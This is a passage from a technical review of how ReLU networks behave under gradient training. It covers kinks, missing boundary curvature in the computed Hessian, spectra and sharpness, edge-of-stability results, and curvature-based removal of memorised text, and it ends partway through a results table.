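The critical points in this theorem could still be artificial. Bolte and Pauwels rule this out for typical runs. If one multiplies every step size by a constant c between 0 and 1, then for almost every c and almost every starting point, SGD approaches only Clarke critical points. The result assumes exact real arithmetic, and SGD can land on a kink more often in floating-point arithmetic.

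Most training uses a constant step size for long stretches. *Convergence of constant step stochastic gradient descent for non-smooth non-convex functions* (Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman, 2021) shows that if the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, then for almost every step size, SGD never lands on a kink. Each step therefore uses the true gradient of the batch loss, and averaging that gradient over batches gives the true gradient of the average loss. The value the software assigns to the gradient at a kink has no effect on training.

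Inside a cell, one step moves θ to θ − γ∇L(θ), which scales small volumes by |det(I − γH)|, where H is the ordinary Hessian. This factor is zero only if 1/γ is an eigenvalue of H, which at a given point and batch is true for only finitely many step sizes. For almost every γ, therefore, if the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, the distribution after the step also has a density. Since kinks take up no volume, the probability of hitting one is zero. An exception is γ = 1 on the loss ½x², where every starting point goes to zero in a single step.

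A random start is necessary. Bianchi and colleagues write F(x) = x as the average of two equally likely functions, one equal to 2x for x < 0 and 0 otherwise, the other equal to 2x for x > 0 and 0 otherwise. If the software assigns slope 0 to both functions at x = 0, SGD started exactly there never moves, although F has slope 1 everywhere.

With a constant step size, SGD keeps fluctuating instead of converging. Bianchi and colleagues prove that, as the step size shrinks, the long-run probability of being more than any fixed distance from the Clarke critical points goes to zero. This result needs conditions that stop the parameters from drifting to infinity, and they note that ReLU networks fail the ones they can verify. They therefore project the parameters back into a large ball and add a little noise to each step. The modified algorithm can also settle on the surface of the ball, at points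 where only the projection holds it in place. The constant-step guarantee for ReLU networks therefore covers a slightly different algorithm from the one people run, though I see nothing in these proofs to suggest that the difference matters when the weights stay moderate.

### The Hessian does not add up to the gradient

A single ReLU shows where second derivatives behave differently from first derivatives, for example when the loss is ½(ReLU(w) − 1)² and the weight w moves from −1 to 1.

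| | For w < 0 | For w > 0 | Integral from −1 to 1 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed gradient | 0 | w − 1 | −0.5 | loss: 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5 |
| Computed Hessian | 0 | 1 | 1 | gradient: 0 to 0, a change of 0 |

The gradient accounts for the whole change in the loss. The Hessian predicts that the gradient will rise by 1, but it does not change, because the Hessian misses the gradient's drop of 1 at w = 0, where the residual is −1 and the outgoing weight is 1.

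Assigning a finite value to the Hessian at w = 0 would not change the integral, since a single point adds nothing to it. Bolte and Pauwels prove that any function recovered from a conservative field must be continuous. The gradient of a ReLU network's loss is discontinuous, so no conservative field of second derivatives can recover it, however those derivatives are defined at the kinks. Averaging the regular Hessian over a smooth data distribution still leaves out the boundary curvature.

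The theorems above therefore justify training with first derivatives, but not using the regular Hessian across a kink. Within one cell, integrating the Hessian gives the correct change in the gradient, so a method that stays inside the cell can rely on it.

Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, draws a related conclusion about proofs that assume a bound on how fast the gradient can change. For one unit with a non-zero target y, two parameter settings just either side of the kink have gradients that differ by a fixed amount. The ratio of the change in gradient to the change in parameters grows like |y|/(2ε) as their separation, which is proportional to ε, shrinks, so no finite bound exists. The result needs some care in interpretation. A two-layer linear network has no global bound either, because its loss is a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights.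 The peculiarity of ReLU is that the bound fails in arbitrarily small neighbourhoods. (Katende extends the argument to deeper networks by calling them piecewise affine in their parameters, which is wrong when several layers train together, but the jump is there all the same.)

Katende also proves that as smooth activations approach ReLU, their bounds grow without limit, and warns against carrying smooth guarantees over to ReLU. This warning is sound for the worst case and doesn't contradict Itin's lemma on softplus, which concerns the average error.

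### What do noisy, finite steps follow?

Limit theorems for tiny steps don't establish what SGD follows when a practical step crosses many kinks at once. One answer, proposed by Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018) in *An Alternative View*, is that SGD descends a smoothed version of the loss, formed by convolving the loss with SGD's own noise.

The idea follows from regrouping the steps. Suppose the full gradient takes the parameters to φ, and the batch noise ω then moves them to φ − ηω, where η is the step size. SGD evaluates the next gradient at this displaced point. On average over the noise, φ therefore moves by −η times the mean gradient over the cloud of possible points φ − ηω. If the cloud has the same shape everywhere, that mean is the gradient of a smoothed loss, obtained by averaging the original loss over the cloud. A larger step or more noise widens the cloud, and local minima narrower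 than the cloud disappear from the smoothed loss.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that SGD gets close to a solution θ* and stays near it with constant probability, provided that the averaged gradient satisfies one-point convexity, meaning that a step against this gradient leads towards θ* from every point. A ReLU network cannot meet this condition over its whole parameter space, because swapping two hidden units gives an equally good solution elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues report that neural network loss surfaces satisfy the condition locally.

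Blurring works on a loss with kinks, but batch noise blurs it imperfectly. A finite dataset has finitely many batches, so the cloud is a finite set of points, and the averaged loss is a mixture of shifted copies of the original, each with kinks. Its jumps in slope are much smaller and more numerous than the original's. The shape of the cloud also changes as the parameters move. For a ReLU network, the blurred loss is therefore a good approximation, but it does not follow exactly from the theorem.

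The curvature of the blurred loss also depends on the training settings. In the single-unit example, a Gaussian cloud of standard deviation s gives the blurred loss a curvature of 0.5 − 0.4/s at w = 0. This is about −3.5 for s = 0.1 and +0.1 for s = 1, while the regular Hessian averaged over the same cloud is 0.5 in both cases. Averaging over the data distribution instead gives a population Hessian that does not depend on the learning rate.

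*Asymptotic normality and optimality in nonsmooth stochastic approximation* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang, 2023) gives a different account for minima that lie on a kink where the loss rises steeply on both sides. On the loss |u| + ½v², for example, SGD drives u quickly towards zero and then bounces across the kink, while v behaves as it would on the smooth loss ½v². The motion that matters is along the line u = 0, called the active surface. Under the paper's conditions, the average of the SGD iterates has Gaussian fluctuations around the minimum, as in classical smooth theory, and the relevant curvature is that of the loss along the active surface.

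Those conditions include that the loss is smooth along the surface and rises at least linearly away from it, that the minimum is isolated and has positive curvature along the surface, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Plain ReLU networks fail the isolation condition. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so minima come in continuous families. Weight decay removes this freedom, though others may remain.

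SGD may be too noisy to stay near an active surface even where one exists. As a rough calculation, suppose n examples put kinks about 1/n apart along one parameter, and the loss rises with slope about 1/n on either side of the minimum. If the batch gradients have standard deviation σ, SGD with step size η typically wanders a distance of nησ²/2 from the kink at the minimum. To stay near that kink, this distance must be well below the 1/n spacing, so η must be well below 2/(n²σ²). With 50,000 examples and σ = 1, that bound is less than one billionth. Ordinary step sizes are far larger, so SGD moves across many kinks and the blurred loss is the better description.

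The exception is a kink that all examples share, as happens when a unit's incoming weights and bias are all zero. The jump in the gradient there does not shrink with n. Minima at which a unit is unused in this way could act as active surfaces.

### Minima inside cells and minima on kinks

Laurent and von Brecht (2018) prove in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* that when a ReLU or leaky ReLU network is trained with the hinge loss, every local minimum lies either on a kink or in a region where the loss is constant. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf), where y is a label of +1 or −1 and f is the network's output.

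The proof uses the multilinear structure from the previous section. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so if we count its corner as a kink too, the loss inside each cell is linear in each weight when the others are held fixed. Its second derivative in each weight is therefore zero, and so is the sum of these derivatives, which makes the loss harmonic. The value of a harmonic function at any point equals its average over a small sphere around that point. At a local minimum, no value on the sphere is lower than the value at the center, so the average can equal that value only if every value on the sphere does. A local minimum inside a cell is therefore flat in every direction.

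This conclusion does not hold for smooth convex losses, because they add curvature of their own. For squared error, the second derivatives with respect to the individual weights sum to the squared length of ∇f, averaged over the examples. This sum is positive unless ∇f is zero on every example. The loss at a point can therefore be lower than the average loss around it, so isolated minima can occur inside cells. The single ReLU above has one at w = 1. The theorem's restriction on maxima still applies, so inside a cell neither squared error nor cross-entropy can have a local maximum unless the loss is constant nearby.

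In the threshold example from the previous section, how often the squared-error minimum falls on a kink depends on the sign of the boundary curvature. With the target 2x − 1, upward jumps at the kinks make up a third of the slope's total rise near the minimum. The minimum is where the slope passes through zero, so it falls exactly on a kink in about a third of large random datasets and inside a cell in the rest.

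With the constant target of 0.25, the slope of the loss jumps downward at the kinks. Where it jumps from positive to negative, the loss has a local maximum, so every minimum lies inside a cell, and there may be several small minima next to each other. In general, a minimum can lie at a kink only if the kink bends the loss upward, and such a minimum responds differently from a smooth one when an example is reweighted.

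A minimum on a kink also complicates the usual check that training has finished, because the gradient does not approach zero there. It stays positive on one side of the kink and negative on the other, although both values are small when there are many examples.

Clarke criticality does not distinguish minima from other stopping places. For example, the peak of −|t| is Clarke critical. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *The Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, use a stricter notion for networks with one hidden layer and squared error. They call a point stationary only if the loss has no negative one-sided slope in any direction, which excludes the peak of −|t|. They define "escape neurons" as hidden units that meet certain conditions on first derivatives. A stationary point without escape neurons must be a local minimum, and in a network with a single output, a stationary point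 with an escape neuron is never a local minimum. First derivatives are therefore enough to tell whether a stationary point of a single-output network is a local minimum, without a Hessian.

### Measurements on image classifiers

The most direct evidence on what finite steps encounter comes from Itin, who trained small convolutional networks with either ReLU or softplus on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The SGD comparison on CIFAR-10 used a thin ResNet with 43,692 parameters and a fixed output layer, and a more conventional ResNet with 176,178 parameters and a trained output layer. Each step used an independently drawn batch of 128 images.

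Late in training, Itin computed how the loss would change along a step and compared this with a quadratic model built from the gradient and the regular Hessian. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the quadratic model's second-order term, for a whole step and for a sixteenth of a step. A negative number means the Hessian overestimates the curvature. The second column gives the product of learning rate and weight decay, because the normalised networks' effective step size depends on it. Softplus widths are relative to the typical size of a pre-activation.

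| Network | Learning rate × weight decay | Activation | Error, full step | Error, 1/16 step | Units changing sign per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0.00003 | ReLU | −8.6% | −7.1% | 1.3% |
| Thin | 0.00003 | softplus, width 0.5 | −4.1% | −0.4% | 1.5% |
| Thin | 0.00003 | softplus, width 0.05 | −2.9% | −0.2% | 1.4% |
| Thin | 0.0001 | ReLU | −10.5% | −9.3% | 2.1% |
| Thin | 0.0001 | softplus, width 0.5 | −4.8% | −0.3% | 2.5% |
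| Thin | 0.0001 | softplus, width 0.05 | −2.3% | +0.1% | 2.4% |
| Thin | 0.001 | ReLU | −23.7% | −12.0% | 6.3% |
| Thin | 0.001 | softplus, width 0.5 | −14.1% | −1.0% | 6.5% |
| Thin | 0.001 | softplus, width 0.05 | −13.0% | −1.1% | 5.6% |
| Conventional | 0.0001 | ReLU | −73.2% | −60.0% | 3.4% |
| Conventional | 0.0001 | softplus, width 0.5 | −10.9% | −0.8% | 5.2% |

Shortening the step nearly eliminates the error for softplus. For ReLU, most of the error remains at the two smaller settings and about half remains at the largest, where ordinary smooth nonlinearity also contributes. One would expect this pattern if the regular Hessian omits part of the curvature.

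About the same share of units change sign with both activations, so the number of switches alone does not show how wrong the Hessian is. The error depends on whether the activation has a kink at the crossing. At the largest setting, a typical step moved the narrow softplus's pre-activations by almost four times the softplus's width. For individual examples, the activation is then very close to a ReLU, yet the average error still behaves as it does for the wide softplus. Katende's worst-case bound diverges, but there was no corresponding failure on average.

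These counts also support the blurred-loss account over the active-surface one, at least for these networks. A single step switches 1% to 7% of the units, so SGD is not following one kink. The ReLU error persists at a sixteenth of a step, where the averaged kinks still act like extra, negative curvature. The kinks did not obviously harm training. The thin networks reached test accuracies of 68% to 71% with ReLU and 68% to 73% with softplus, and the conventional network reached 80% with ReLU and 75% with softplus.

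The error is by far the largest for the conventional ReLU network, whose regular Hessian overestimates the curvature along a step by a factor of nearly four. The size of the gradients gives a separate estimate of the actual curvature, because when the loss is no longer changing on average, the first-order decrease from each step must balance the second-order increase. The ratio of actual to computed curvature is 0.273 by this estimate, compared with 0.268 from the direct measurement. Across all 20 SGD runs, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.974. However, the factor of four comes from a single run, and that run failed another check. Its curvature along the mean gradient came out larger than the largest estimated eigenvalue, which is impossible for a fixed matrix. Itin excludes the run from statements about the spectrum, and I would treat the factor of four as an indication that the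 error can be large, not as a typical value.

In further runs with momentum, Itin compared the actual change in the gradient over a step with the change predicted by the Hessian at the start, both measured along the step. The difference between the two, divided by the error in the loss, gives the exponent with which that error grows with step length. The exponent should be 2 if the error comes from curvature at kinks that the Hessian misses, and 3 if it comes from a smooth cubic term. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.0 to 2.2 for the ReLU networks and 2.8 to 2.9 for the softplus networks without collapsed channels.

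Comparing the regular Hessian at both ends of a step detects the problem in the softplus networks but not in the ReLU networks. In the softplus networks, the change in curvature was 5.0 to 5.5 times the error in the loss, close to the 6 that a cubic term implies. In the ReLU networks, it was only 0.1 to 0.9 times the error, so the two Hessians can be nearly equal even when both mispredict the gradient between the two points.

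On CIFAR-100, Itin could not separate the contribution of the kinks. The softplus ratio was about 3.4, which suggests a substantial fourth-order term. For ReLU, two runs with the same settings but different random seeds had errors of opposite sign, +3.4% and −3.3%, and the errors in the remaining runs were too small to measure. The output layer was fixed at a scale that kept the training loss high, so the dataset is not the only difference from the CIFAR-10 runs. A pilot with a different kind of normalisation found positive boundary curvature, so the overestimate on CIFAR-10 may not hold for ReLU networks in general.

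## Do the Hessian spectrum and sharpness of a ReLU network describe real structure?

The largest Hessian eigenvalues of a ReLU network mostly describe real structure, because they come from a part of the Hessian that involves only first derivatives of the network. The rest of the spectrum is harder to trust, and training methods that use a second derivative in every update can fail outright on ReLU networks.

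### How researchers compute a spectrum

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store. Software can still multiply the Hessian by a vector v without storing the matrix. It computes the gradient, takes the dot product with v, and differentiates the result, which takes about as much compute as a few ordinary gradients. The Lanczos algorithm repeats this multiplication from a random starting vector and builds a much smaller matrix, whose eigenvalues approximate the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues and the overall shape of its spectrum.

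*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) applied Lanczos to full-sized image classifiers. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024) tested the stability of Lanczos on networks with 20,000 to 300,000 parameters, using five random starting vectors. Changing the number of iterations left about the first 90% of the computed eigenvalues unchanged, while the rest dropped to the level of rounding error.

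On a ReLU network, differentiating twice gives the regular Hessian, which omits the boundary curvature. A second way to multiply the Hessian by v is to compute the gradient at two points a short distance apart along v and divide the difference by the distance. As in the threshold example, the result includes the boundary curvature if many kinks lie between the points. A disagreement between the two methods that doesn't shrink as the points move closer is therefore a sign that kinks matter, and checking for it takes little compute. Software normally uses the first method, so a published spectrum of a ReLU network normally describes the regular Hessian.

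### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Trained classifiers tend to have similar Hessian spectra, with most eigenvalues in a bulk near zero and a few far above it. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) describes a finer pattern for a problem with C classes: one isolated eigenvalue at the top, C − 1 somewhat smaller ones, and a cluster of C(C − 1) just beyond the bulk. With ten classes, these groups contain 1, 9 and 90 eigenvalues.

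The Gauss–Newton matrix explains the pattern. For cross-entropy, it equals the average of ggᵀ over the examples and over labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities, where g is the gradient of the loss for the drawn label. These gradients cluster by the example's true class and the drawn label. Gradients in the same cluster share a common direction, so their contributions add up to a large eigenvalue along it. Their individual differences are spread over many directions and add little to any one of them.

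Papyan tests this explanation by subtracting one component at a time from the matrix. Removing the mean of all the gradients eliminates the top outlier, removing the differences between class means eliminates the next C − 1, and removing the differences between drawn labels eliminates the cluster. He also proves that in multinomial logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, the ratio of outliers to bulk predicts the misclassification rate. The outliers therefore carry information about the task, at least in that model.

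For VGG11, a convolutional ReLU network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits per class, *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* attributes the outliers in the Hessian spectrum to the Gauss–Newton matrix and most of the bulk to the residual term. On the training data, the Gauss–Newton matrix's bulk was much narrower than the full Hessian's.

Singh and Hofmann's *Closed form of the Hessian Spectrum for some Neural Networks* derives the same division exactly for a small model with one input, one hidden layer of m linear units without biases, and squared error. Of the 2m eigenvalues, m − 1 equal the average product of input and residual, m − 1 equal the negative of that average, and two are outliers. At convergence the average is zero, so the 2m − 2 bulk eigenvalues are also zero. One outlier remains, equal to the mean squared input times the sum of the squared weights. With ReLU units,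 the Hessian splits into one such problem for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

This ReLU model is unusually well behaved because it has no biases, so every unit switches at an input of exactly zero, whatever its weights. An example changes sides only when an incoming weight passes through zero, so there is no boundary curvature elsewhere and the computed spectrum is complete. With biases, the switching points could move through the data.

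### Why the outliers survive the kinks

The Gauss–Newton matrix depends on the gradient of the network's output and contains no second derivative of the activation function. In a ReLU network, that gradient exists everywhere except at a kink. When a unit switches on or off for one example, that example's contribution to the matrix jumps, but the average over a smooth data distribution changes continuously.

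For cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton matrix G also has a meaning that does not require a twice-differentiable network. When the parameters move by a small amount δ, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (the standard measure of difference between distributions) between the old and new predicted probabilities is half of δᵀGδ, to second order. Kinks do not change this result, because a unit switches on or off for only a share of examples proportional to the length of δ. Each of these examples contributes an error proportional to the square of that length, so their total effect is of third order. Equivalently, the boundary curvature vanishes when the network's own predictions serve as the targets, because the average residual is then zero at every input.

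The outputs of a ReLU network are therefore sensitive to parameter changes along directions with large Gauss–Newton eigenvalues. Whether these eigenvalues also give the curvature of the training loss depends on the residual term and the boundary curvature.

In *Rethinking Activation Functions*, Peng, Zheng and Liu (October 2026) trained a one-block ReLU network to imitate a fixed teacher network, with a constant subtracted from each activation. After the first 100 updates, the largest eigenvalue of the exact Hessian stayed close to that of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the residual term, for most of training. They prove that, while no unit switches on or off, the gap between these two eigenvalues is at most the average of the residual's length times the input's length, so the gap must be small when the network fits the teacher well.

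Both matrices in this comparison omit the boundary curvature, so their agreement does not show that kinks are harmless. But the boundary curvature also shrinks with the residual, so a network that fits well is a favourable case for both approximations. The convolutional ReLU networks that Itin trained on CIFAR-10 were a less favourable case.

Peng and colleagues also identify a source of large eigenvalues that is easy to mistake for an effect of kinks. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is positive, and this shared mean adds a large curvature in one direction of the next layer's weights. If pre-activations have variance 1/3, as in their setup at initialisation, the mean output is 0.230 and its variance about 0.114. For 200 uncorrelated units, the curvature in the shared direction is then about 94 times the curvature in any other. Subtracting the mean removes this outlier without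 moving any kinks, and the networks trained that way had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues throughout. GELU's mean output is half of ReLU's in the same setup, so a difference in sharpness between a ReLU network and a GELU network may not be due to smoothness at all.

### The edge of stability

Sharpness limits the step size. Near a minimum with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step, so the distance grows if h exceeds 2/η.

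*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that when gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step, the sharpness typically rises to about this limit, 2/η, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer stretches.

The most persuasive experiment in that paper cut the learning rate partway through training, once the sharpness had reached 2/η. The sharpness began rising at once and stopped only at the new, higher limit or when training finished. This happened on a fully connected tanh network and a convolutional ReLU network, with both squared error and cross-entropy. It is strong evidence that the computed sharpness tracks something that controls the training dynamics, including in a network with kinks.

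*Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) compared the activations more directly by replacing tanh with ReLU in a CIFAR-10 experiment. The results were largely similar, including in deeper networks with four hidden layers of 200 units.

These results suggest that boundary curvature is modest along the sharpest direction of those ReLU networks. If it cancelled 10% of the regular curvature there, gradient descent would become unstable only when the computed sharpness reached 2.2/η, which would be hard to notice among the oscillations. If it cancelled nearly three quarters, as in Itin's most extreme run, the limit would be about 7.3/η, which would be obvious in any plot. However, Itin measured curvature along SGD steps, which need not follow the sharpest direction.

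The computed sharpness can still give the wrong limit on the learning rate. In the earlier example with one threshold and a constant target, the regular Hessian at the minimum is 0.25 and the population Hessian is 0.125. At a learning rate of 10, the regular Hessian implies instability, since 10 × 0.25 exceeds 2, while the population Hessian implies convergence. On 1,000 random examples, the first prediction is correct within a cell, since gradient descent cannot settle at the bottom of any single one, and the second is correct across cells, since it stays within a few hundredths of the minimum. With the target 2x − 1, the regular Hessian is 1/3 and the population Hessian is 1/2. A learning rate of 5 therefore looks safe from the regular Hessian, but gradient descent overshoots by more each time unless it happens to land in the cell that contains the minimum.

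### Measuring stability without a second derivative

Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, explain the phenomenon with a quantity that needs no Hessian. The directional smoothness of a step from w to y is

D = [L(y) − L(w) − ∇L(w) · (y − w)] / (½‖y − w‖²)

This is the average curvature that the step actually encountered, worked out from two loss values and one gradient. Substituting a step of gradient descent gives an exact identity:

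change in loss = −η (1 − ηD/2) ‖∇L‖²

If the gradient is nonzero, the loss falls when D is below 2/η and rises when D is above it. So if the loss first falls steadily and then oscillates, D must start below 2/η and later move back and forth across it. Islamov and colleagues confirm this on a fully connected network and a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The identity holds on a ReLU network despite its kinks. The link between D and sharpness is less secure because it relies on Taylor's theorem for a loss with two continuous derivatives. Under that assumption, D equals the curvature in the step's direction at some point along the step. In the constant-target example with unlimited data, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 gives D ≈ 0.142. The regular Hessian falls from 0.3 to 0.2 during this step, so it never equals D. The population Hessian falls from 0.175 to 0.075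 and does equal D at some point.

Directional smoothness is thus a better check of stability on networks with kinks, but it explains less than sharpness does. Islamov and colleagues acknowledge that directional smoothness reaches 2/η almost by definition once the loss oscillates. It also describes only the step taken, whereas sharpness covers every direction and can be computed before the step.

Their other experiments show that the optimiser matters too. They define a generalised sharpness that uses the optimiser's own measure of distance instead of ordinary length. For a method that moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, this quantity settled near 2/η on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, while the ordinary sharpness stayed well below that value. Training can therefore be close to instability even when the ordinary sharpness is low, whether or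 not the network has kinks.

### What flatness guarantees in shallow networks

If large learning rates exclude sharp solutions, they may also exclude complicated functions. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for networks with one input, one hidden layer and squared error. The graph of such a network consists of straight segments that meet at corners. Unit j, with incoming weight w_j and outgoing weight v_j, changes the slope by |w_j v_j| at its corner.

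The core of the argument is short when the network fits every data point exactly, so that the Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix:

1. The largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the output's average gradient over the data.
2. The output bias contributes 1 to that squared length. Unit j contributes a multiple of v_j² through its incoming parameters and a multiple of w_j² through its outgoing weight. Together these are at least 2|w_j v_j| times a factor that depends on where the corner lies among the data.
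3. If the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η, the weighted sum of all slope changes is at most 1/η − ½.

The parameter Hessian therefore limits how much the function can bend as its input varies. This guarantee is weak near the edges of the data because the factor in the second step shrinks there.

Qiao and colleagues extend the bound to noisy labels, where the fit is not exact and the residual term remains. The bound becomes 1/η − ½ plus a term that grows with the noise and the root mean squared error. Gradient descent then cannot settle on a function that passes through every noisy point unless the learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller, regardless of the number of hidden units. If the training error is also below the noise level, the squared error away from the edges falls nearly as fast as n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible rate. In their simulations, larger learning rates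 produced functions with fewer corners.

These theorems assume a twice-differentiable minimum, which here means that no data point sits exactly at a corner of the function. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, argue that this assumption loses no generality, because the excluded parameters have zero volume and each has differentiable points arbitrarily close to it. This is a good argument with respect to the function, since shifting a corner slightly hardly changes the network's output.

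This answer is weaker for training. Under the theory, gradient descent can converge only where the sharpness is at most 2/η, but it may hover near a kink without converging. In the constant-target example with a learning rate of 10, training stays close to a minimum whose sharpness is 0.25, above the limit of 0.2. The claim that training enforces the bound therefore rests partly on edge-of-stability measurements for networks that do not fit the data exactly. Qiao and Wang call the connection to gradient descent "somewhat loose".

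Logistic loss, which classifiers use, causes a more serious failure. Qiao and Wang construct networks that fit any labels on n evenly spaced points with outputs of size γ and have sharpness at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). That expression is about 0.0004 when n = 100 and γ = 20. As the outputs grow, the curvature of the loss and the residuals both approach zero, so a network that has memorised random labels can be arbitrarily flat.

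Flatness still limits how much the function bends between the leftmost and rightmost inputs at which the network is uncertain. Qiao and Wang prove nearly optimal error rates in the corresponding region under further assumptions. Low sharpness in a confident classifier is therefore poor evidence that it has learned a simple rule. Kinks do not cause this failure, because the construction shifts the corners slightly off the data points to keep the loss twice differentiable.

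### The rescaling objection

Another long-standing objection is that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled across layers. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing the next by the same number changes the Hessian but not the function. For the one-unit network v · ReLU(wx) at x = 1, with a target of 1, the sharpness is v² + w². The network computes the same function with w = v = 1 as with w = 10 and v = 0.1, but its sharpness is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. As Qiao and Wang recount, Dinh and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to show that sharp solutions can generalise.

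The rescaling objection is correct about sharpness as a property of the function. It shows that high sharpness need not be bad, but it leaves open whether low sharpness is good. Rescaling can raise v² + w² without limit but cannot lower it below 2|vw|, which is the same for every rescaled copy. The stable-minima theorems use this lower bound, so the objection does not invalidate them.

Gradient descent also depends on the network's parameterization. The second copy of the one-unit network requires a learning rate about 50 times smaller, because a small change in v has a large effect on its output. Sharpness in the actual parameters is therefore the right quantity for describing training.

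Comparisons of raw sharpness between normalised networks mean little if the networks' weights have different lengths. When normalisation follows a layer, multiplying the layer's weights by α leaves the outputs unchanged but divides the Hessian for those weights by α². Itin therefore works with the direction of each group of weights and an effective learning rate of η/r², where r is the length of the group. Multiplying the weights by α and the learning rate by α² then changes neither how the directions move during training nor the product of learning rate and curvature.

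Kinks do not cause the rescaling problem either. Linear networks have the same symmetry, and so do networks with SwiGLU, whose linear branch can be multiplied by any nonzero factor if the next layer is divided by it.

### When an update needs the second derivative

The missing curvature does the clearest harm when a training method uses the Hessian directly. *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) studies a penalty on the length of the gradient, which is meant to steer training towards flat regions. The training objective is L + ρ‖∇L‖, where ρ sets the penalty's strength, so each update contains the product of the Hessian and the gradient.

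They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, the ReLU and GELU versions performed similarly, both reaching 76.8% on ImageNet. As ρ increased to 0.1, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU.

To find the cause, Dauphin and colleagues changed only the second derivative that the software used in their ImageNet experiments, leaving the outputs and ordinary gradients the same.

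| Activation | Second derivative used by the software | Result with the gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | its own | accuracy improves |
| ReLU | 0 | accuracy falls |
| "Augmented" ReLU | a Gaussian bump of area 1 around zero | nearly matches GELU |
| "Diminished" GELU | 0 | poor, similar to ReLU |

This evidence is unusually clean because the two ReLU rows describe the same function, as do the two GELU rows. Dauphin and colleagues interpret the missing information as the benefit of moving to a region where different units are active. Boundary curvature makes that interpretation precise, since the bump in the augmented ReLU is a blurred estimate of that curvature. The convergence theorems in the previous section do not apply here because they require a continuous loss, and this penalty jumps at kinks.

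A narrower bump can be worse. Dauphin and colleagues also tested versions of GELU progressively closer to ReLU, and accuracy with the penalty fell, while ordinary training was unaffected. Like a very narrow softplus, a narrow bump covers few examples, so each batch gives a very noisy estimate of the curvature, and the penalty adds that noise to every training step.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) avoids the problem. It takes a trial step uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original point. The difference between the gradients at the trial and original points includes the jumps at any kinks in between. SAM worked with both activations and matched the GELU results of the explicit penalty, although these comparisons used only two random seeds.

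The paper's experiments on weight noise are harder to interpret. Adding random noise to the weights approximately penalises the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. Dauphin and colleagues compared weight noise with penalties on the full Hessian's trace and on the Gauss–Newton trace alone. The Gauss–Newton penalty improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the other two methods barely helped. They conclude that the residual term matters and that penalising it is harmful.

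For a ReLU network without normalisation, however, the diagonal of the residual term is zero inside a cell, so the two trace penalties have the same expected value. The tested networks do use normalisation, which adds diagonal entries, and each trace estimate used a single random sample. The observed difference may therefore come from normalisation or sampling noise rather than the activation function.

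Physics-informed learning, which trains a network to solve a differential equation, has the same difficulty. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) studies a loss that contains the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. The loss uses only first derivatives, but its gradient with respect to the parameters involves the activation's second derivative, and automatic differentiation omits the contribution at ReLU's corner. Computing the gradient from differences between loss values fixed the failure on the test problem, but the loss surface remained very noisy until squared ReLU replaced ReLU.

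Setting ReLU's second derivative to zero at the corner is a computational convention, as *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) stresses, and does not guarantee convergence. The convention is often acceptable in methods that only report a Hessian, but its errors accumulate in methods that use the Hessian at every step.

### Finding memorisation in the curvature of weights

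*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature to decompose weight matrices and find the components that recite memorised training data. The loss on a single memorised example usually has high curvature, because small changes to the weights destroy the recitation. But each memorised example depends on its own directions in weight space. Averaged over a large dataset, the loss looks flat along those directions, while it keeps substantial curvature along directions that many examples share.

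Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher information matrix. For cross-entropy loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. For each weight matrix, K-FAC needs only two smaller matrices, the second moments of the layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs. Pairs of eigenvectors, one from each of these matrices, split the weights into components ordered by curvature. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature, up to a chosen share of the total (60% in the language models), and sets the rest to zero.

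They compare this edit with two alternatives on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. One uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to discard small components of the weights, without any information about the loss. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| | Unedited | K-FAC | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
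|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
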